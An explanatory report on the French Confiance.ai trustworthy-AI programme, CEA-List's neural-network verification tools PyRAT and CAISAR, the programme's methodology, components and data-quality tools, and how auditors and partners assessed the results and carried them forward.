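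CEA-List helped pay for the competition's computing in 2025, and one of its researchers co-authored the 2026 report. These ties are a small concern because the scoring is automatic and the organisers publish the results. PyRAT also did well on a separate benchmark that hides counterexamples to see which verification tools issue false proofs. It was one of two tools that the benchmark's creators judged correct.

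The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, may matter more for CEA-List's position. Two people at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it finished ahead of a tool that CEA-List had been developing for seven years. The Stony Brook group had long experience of verification, but building a good verification tool still takes much less work than it used to.

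PyRAT also won the AI Safety Challenge run by AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, on 30 April 2025, according to CEA-List's *Awards and distinctions* (2025). CEA-List does not describe the task or the other entrants, so the win is harder to interpret than the VNN-COMP results. That September, an automatic classifier from CEA-List took third place in the competition on Renault's weld images.

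### One language for several provers

With so many tools, a company has to choose one and learn its input format. CEA-List's CAISAR addresses this by letting the user write the property once, in a language called WhyML, and translating it for whichever tools can handle it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the general form of a property: for every input *x*, if *P(x)* holds, then *Q(f(x), x)* must hold, where *f* is the model. For provers that work by looking for a counterexample, CAISAR negates the statement and has them search for an *x* that satisfies *P* but not *Q*.

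*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) lists PyRAT, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum and AIMOS among the tools CAISAR uses. CAISAR also uses SAVer, which handles support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. CAISAR is open source under the LGPLv2 licence, and a company can run it entirely with other developers' provers. PyRAT is closed source, though CEA-List offers a free academic licence.

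The main addition in 2025 lets engineers write a property for CAISAR in its original units, together with the rescaling rule. Property 1 sets a limit of 1,500, but the ACAS Xu networks work on rescaled numbers, in which 1,500 becomes about 3.99. Somebody normally does this conversion by hand, outside the proof, and a mistake would lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. CAISAR builds the rescaling rule into the network as additional operations, so that the proof covers the conversion too.

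Alberti and colleagues tried each of the ten properties on one network, and PyRAT and nnenum both settled fewer in original units than in rescaled form. PyRAT proved six in rescaled form and two in original units, and ran out of time on the others. nnenum settled all ten in rescaled form and seven in original units, crashing on the other three. PyRAT's developers had settled 185 of 186 checks with their own settings, so its poor results here are probably partly due to the configuration.

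The experiment also showed why using several provers is better than using one. Marabou's Python version reported counterexamples to three properties, expressed in original units, that should have had none. It also contradicted Marabou itself on another property, expressed in rescaled form. An engineer with only the Python version would have rejected a sound network. Alberti and colleagues noticed the conflict because they had sent the same specification to all the provers, and they reported an inconsistency between the two versions to Marabou's developers.

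Building parts of the specification into the network also lets CAISAR express properties that involve two networks. For example, an engineer could ask whether a compressed copy for embedded hardware always stays within 0.125 of the original network's output. CAISAR joins both networks into one and passes the result to an ordinary prover. So far, all the provers have timed out on a comparison of this kind. On a property about two networks in sequence, PyRAT and nnenum timed out after an hour, and only Marabou's Python version returned an answer, which was that the property was false.

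Other tools are now moving in this direction. In 2026, VNN-COMP introduced a version of its specification language that can describe several networks at once, along with two ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in that version. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT supports the new version, using zonotopes to track relations between networks just as it does between neurons.

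## What the programme had delivered by its end in 2024 and how it was judged

Confiance.ai's two main outputs, an end-to-end methodology and a catalogue of components, cover a company's work on a model from deciding its purpose and collecting data to running it safely. AIMOS, PyRAT and CAISAR all cover one part of this work, examining a model that already exists. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) presents the two outputs as a "digital common good" that any business can use.

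### The end-to-end methodology

The methodology is a guide to building and running a system with a machine-learning component. It extends an established engineering standard, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association, which now maintains it. IRT SystemX (2025) gives the phases as specifying, designing, assessing and operating a system, and *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* divides the engineering into smaller steps. For a weld inspector, a user would go through them roughly as follows:

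1. Domain specification: engineers write down what the model must decide and in which conditions, such as the camera angles and the range of brightness.
2. Data engineering: they collect and label photographs, and check that these match the specified conditions.
3. Design and implementation: they choose a type of model, train it and turn it into software.
4. Evaluation: they measure accuracy, robustness and any other property the application needs.
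5. Deployment and operation: they install the model on the factory's hardware and monitor the images it receives.

After a poor result, the user returns to an earlier step. If the model fails on dim photographs, engineers can collect more of them or train a different model. They can also narrow the specified conditions and leave dim images to the operator, which takes less effort but means the model handles fewer of the images.

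For the evaluation step, *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms* (Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, 2022) listed 24 properties in the first version of a guideline, ranging from accuracy and robustness to maintainability, usability and "ethics by design". Gabriel Pedroza, who worked at CEA, and his CEA colleague Zakaria Chihani also contributed to a paper on trustworthiness by Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023). CEA therefore helped decide what engineers should measure, as well as supplying tools to measure it.

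Some of these properties are much harder to measure than accuracy. Ethics by design, for example, has no agreed unit. A company that wants one overall score also has to decide how much weight to give each property. In the competitions that the European Trustworthy AI Association organises, the company that supplies the problem chooses the properties and metrics. Two systems with the same score may therefore have been judged by different criteria.

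Renault's weld inspection was the first full trial of the methodology. Thales applied the methodology to object detection in aerial images. According to IRT SystemX, Thales checked that the algorithm was correct, added synthetic images to the training data, and then evaluated and monitored performance with the recommended properties and scores. IRT SystemX calls these "initial steps" that must come before industrial rollout, so Thales had not yet put the result into service.

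### The catalogue and its size

The catalogue has nine functional sets. Six cover engineering work: end-to-end engineering, the data lifecycle, the lifecycle of models and components, component evaluation, component rollout, and management of the system in operation. The other three deal with properties of a model: robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification.

Counts of what the programme produced vary:

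| Count | Methods and documents | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Partners, March 2024 | 120 documents | More than 60 components, 30 of them developed in the programme |
| Cour des comptes, November 2025 | No figure | More than 100 components |
| European Trustworthy AI Association, November 2025 | More than 130 guidelines | 50 tools |

The summary of the closing white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, mentions components and "numerous guidelines" but gives no totals, so it does not resolve the differences between the counts. The rise from 120 documents to more than 130 is easy to explain, since the programme still had six months to run in March 2024. Licences may explain the fall in the number of tools, since the Association distributes its collection as open source, which rules out closed-source tools such as PyRAT. The Cour des comptes may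 have included documents in its figure.

In the March 2024 count, about half of the components came from outside the programme. Partners had built some of them earlier, and the programme's contribution was to assess them and explain where they fit in the methodology.

### What CEA helped to build besides its verification tools

CEA took part in at least four other outputs, three of them with other organisations.

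| Output | Purpose | Who worked on it | Where partners tried or used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQM | Measuring the quality of a dataset | IRT SystemX, Atos, CEA | Naval Group, Valeo |
| TADkit | Finding anomalies in time series | IRT SystemX, Air Liquide, CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry, Thales | Air Liquide, Naval Group |
| Pixano | Labelling images and video | CEA-List | The programme's data guide, on which Renault commented |
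| Assurance cases | Arguing that a system is safe | CEA, IRT SystemX, IRT Saint Exupéry, Thales, Apsys, ONERA | A trial on the robustness of models |

DQM (Data Quality Metrics) is an open-source Python library. IRT SystemX's *DQM* (2025) divides its metrics into those that need only the data, such as representativeness, and those that also depend on the system, such as coverage.

Representativeness is about proportions. Take a camera that must work equally often in morning, midday, evening and night light, and a training set of 1,000 pictures split 400, 300, 200 and 100. An even split would give 250 of each. The chi-squared test, which DQM includes, squares each difference from the expected number, divides it by that number and adds up the results:

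χ² = (150² + 50² + 50² + 150²) / 250 = 200

In a random sample of pictures from four equally common lighting conditions, χ² would exceed 7.8 only about one time in twenty, so a value of 200 means the set is clearly unbalanced.

The test is less useful for small sets. Twenty pictures in the same proportions (8, 6, 4 and 2) give χ² = 4 and pass, although they are just as unbalanced. Entropy, a measure of how evenly items are spread, depends only on the proportions. According to Safenai's *DQM-ML*, researchers in Confiance.ai developed an entropy-based metric for the library. The same page lists tests against uniform and normal distributions, so an engineer whose conditions follow another distribution has to adapt the data or the test.

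In its simplest form, coverage is the share of the required combinations of conditions that appear in the data. The example includes all four kinds of light, but the camera may also have to work in both dry and wet weather, which makes eight combinations. If the set has no pictures from a wet night, it covers seven of the eight, or 87.5%, and adding more pictures from dry evenings would not raise that figure. DQM's "data-model coverage" also takes account of the model that uses the data.

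IRT SystemX reports that Naval Group and Valeo have built DQM into their own methodologies. CEA's share of the work is unclear. *DQM*, the library's scientific paper by Chaouche, Randon and colleagues, lists five authors, all affiliated with IRT SystemX and one also with Valeo, but none with CEA.

**TADkit** detects anomalies in time series, which are sequences of measurements such as the pressure in a tank every second. An anomaly may be a sign of a failing sensor or machine. TADkit puts several detection methods behind one interface so that an engineer can compare them on the same data. One method detects when the readings start to behave differently. Another uses a neural network trained to reconstruct signals, and scores how unusual a signal is by how well the network reconstructs it.

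IRT SystemX's *Improving data reliability in critical industrial systems* (2025) describes TADkit as a demonstrator that brings together more than ten "operational" components, but puts it at technology readiness level 3. On the usual nine-point scale, level 3 is an experimental proof of concept and level 9 is a system proven in use, so a company would have much to do before relying on TADkit in a plant.

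IRT SystemX's documentation for TADkit lists two of the programme's methods, including the one based on reconstruction, as no longer accessible. IRT SystemX's description of the current package, *Unified interface for time series anomaly detection*, names two other methods from the programme, alongside standard ones from the public library scikit-learn.

**Pixano** is the clearest CEA contribution because CEA-List developed it alone. People use it to label images and video, and its pre-trained models propose labels to make the work faster and cheaper. The programme's data guide pairs it with DebiAI, an IRT SystemX tool for finding biases in data and comparing models. An engineer can find suspicious images with DebiAI and then correct their labels in Pixano. In IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* (2025), a Renault representative calls the two tools very useful because they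 are accessible and fit into different work environments. However, the representative describes what Renault hopes to do with the programme's platform, not a factory that regularly uses Pixano.

**Assurance cases** are structured arguments that a system has a required property. An engineer starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can settle each of them. For a weld inspector, the broad claim might be that the system lets through no more than a stated share of defective welds. It could rest on four narrower claims:

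- The test photographs represent the production line.
- The model finds the defects in them.
- Its answers stay stable within set limits of blur and brightness.
- A monitor catches images outside those limits.

DQM could provide evidence for the first claim and AIMOS for the third. According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project*, the method suits AI because engineers cannot base their trust only on practices that experience and standards have validated.

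If an engineer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, the engineer can be only about 81% sure (0.95⁴) that all four hold. *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to record doubts about each claim, in words as well as numbers, and carry them through a standard argument, and tries it on a case about the robustness of models.

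CEA's part in this work is visible mainly at the start. Its researcher Morayo Adedjouma is the first author of the slides *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases* (Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues, 2022), where her name is misspelled. IRT Saint Exupéry's teams later built the method into Capella, a tool for modelling complex systems, so that engineers could keep the design and the safety argument together. Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases* lists ONERA (the French aerospace research centre), IRT Saint Exupéry and Thales as IRT SystemX's partners in this work, but not CEA.

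### How the partners and their funder judged the results

In the March 2024 release from IRT SystemX, Juliette Mattioli of Thales, who chaired the steering committee, called the results "remarkable in many respects" and in keeping with the programme's goals. Bruno Bonnell, the Secretary General for Investment, called them significant. Both had a stake in the programme, since Mattioli's company had helped to run it and Bonnell was responsible for France 2030, which paid for it. Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide, who chaired the executive committee, was more reserved, saying that many scientific and technological challenges remained and that technology transfer was a priority.

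The most concrete success the partners reported is at Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count gas bottles stored outdoors. The company had trained its model mainly on sunny daytime pictures, so the count became less reliable at night and in rain or snow. IRT SystemX developed NeuralDE, a library that removes raindrops and snowflakes from pictures and turns night images into daytime ones before the model receives them. Air Liquide therefore did not have to retrain the model.

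According to IRT SystemX, NeuralDE halved the night-time counting error and raised accuracy to above 98%. If both figures use the same measure, the original system was already more than 96% accurate, though halving the remaining errors is still useful for an inventory. The project lead also says that Air Liquide deployed NeuralDE in its production pipeline, which goes well beyond a trial.

But a wrong bottle count rarely injures anyone, so this success is weak evidence about critical systems. An image converter that invents or erases an object would be far more serious in a vehicle than in a storage yard. The figures come from NeuralDE's own developer, IRT SystemX, which does not list CEA among the library's contributors.

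Partners have also adopted the methodology in their own engineering. Thales (2026) published an "End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle" in January 2026, crediting Confiance.ai with pioneering methods for trustworthy AI across sectors. This is good evidence that one large company still used the ideas after the funding ended, though Thales was a founding partner and had shaped the methodology.

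### The public auditors' view

The Cour des comptes had no stake in the programme, but its November 2025 report on the national AI strategy says little about it. The passage on the Grand Défi describes Confiance.ai as a platform of software tools for industry. It credits the programme with putting more than a hundred components online, "à divers niveaux de maturité" (at various levels of maturity), and publishing a first white paper in October 2022. It does not say whether the components work well, how many companies use them or whether they were worth the money, and it does not mention CEA-List.

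The auditors' broader praise is not an assessment of Confiance.ai either. They call France's progress on trustworthy AI in 2023–2025 significant, but the examples in their section on the subject are European testing facilities, a new national institute for AI evaluation and safety, and a ranking of language models for French. An earlier report from April 2023 covered research and higher education, whereas the auditors place the Grands Défis in the economic part of the strategy.

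The 2025 report cites an evaluation of another state scheme, "Challenges IA", which paid for AI projects on problems set by companies and public bodies. The evaluation, by the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, found that these sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously evaluated its robustness for the intended use. Confiance.ai's tools address this weakness. The adoption rate for Confiance.ai's own use cases would be the best measure of its success, but neither the auditors nor the partners give one.

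### Generative AI

The programme planned its work before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its closing white paper acknowledges that it did not study generative AI. Some of its work did use the technology. Air Liquide's conversion of night images relied on generative AI, and the white paper also mentions experience with a language-processing use case. But using a generative model to clean up a picture does not show that the model is trustworthy. Testing a chatbot is also harder than testing a weld-inspection system, which has only three possible answers that a test can compare directly. A chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so a test that required an exact match would report many false failures.

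### Who maintains the results

The partners wanted a permanent body to look after the methodology and tools. Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales led a one-year incubation programme, supported by France 2030, that produced about 30 open-source releases. The European Trustworthy AI Association followed in September 2025 as a non-profit in Brussels. By November, more than 30 organisations had joined, according to the association. They came from several European countries and Canada, but were fewer than the roughly fifty that had taken part in Confiance.ai.

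CEA was not one of the six organisations that led the incubation, and it is unclear whether it later became a member. It was also not among the eight partners the French government named for the planned body, but nearly all of those were foreign because the aim was to make the work more international. CEA-List's *A European strategy* lists the alliances in which the institute helps to represent CEA. They include ADRA, for AI, data and robotics, and BDVA, for big data, but not the Association. The Association cooperates with both, so CEA-List is at least indirectly connected to it.

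Other organisations have taken over parts of the results. The company Safenai hosts a newer version of DQM, which lacks the diversity metrics of the original. ActuIA reports that Airbus Protect offers tools for complying with regulations and that Sopra Steria helps companies put trustworthy AI into production. IRT SystemX and the engineering school CentraleSupélec started a specialised master's programme in September 2024, with 12 students in the first year.

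### New research without CEA, and CEA-List's own path

IRT SystemX took up generative AI in a 48-month project called CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"), which it announced on 26 June 2026. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) says the project will also cover hybrid AI, such as neural networks combined with physical models. The project has about ten planned use cases, including a chatbot that answers questions about past flights and a system that proposes routes for ships. The partners intend to add to the methodology and tools that the Association maintains, and to adapt them to the rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act.

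The initial partners are Naval Group, Octopize, Safenai, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales, ONERA, Paris-Saclay University and IRT SystemX. CEA is absent, but so are seven of the other twelve core partners of Confiance.ai, including Airbus, Renault and Inria, so its absence does not indicate a particular quarrel or failure. The project remains open to new partners.

CEA-List continued its work on verification, with new results for PyRAT and CAISAR in 2025. It had also begun its own project with Thales on generative AI before Confiance.ai ended and two years before CSIA began. In June 2024, CEA and Thales announced a partnership on trusted generative AI for defence, mainly for intelligence and command, according to ASDNews' *Thales and CEA Partner on Trusted Generative AI for Defence* (2024). CEA-List says its researchers bring expertise in AI safety and security, while Thales contributes its AI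 accelerator and its knowledge of the defence sector.
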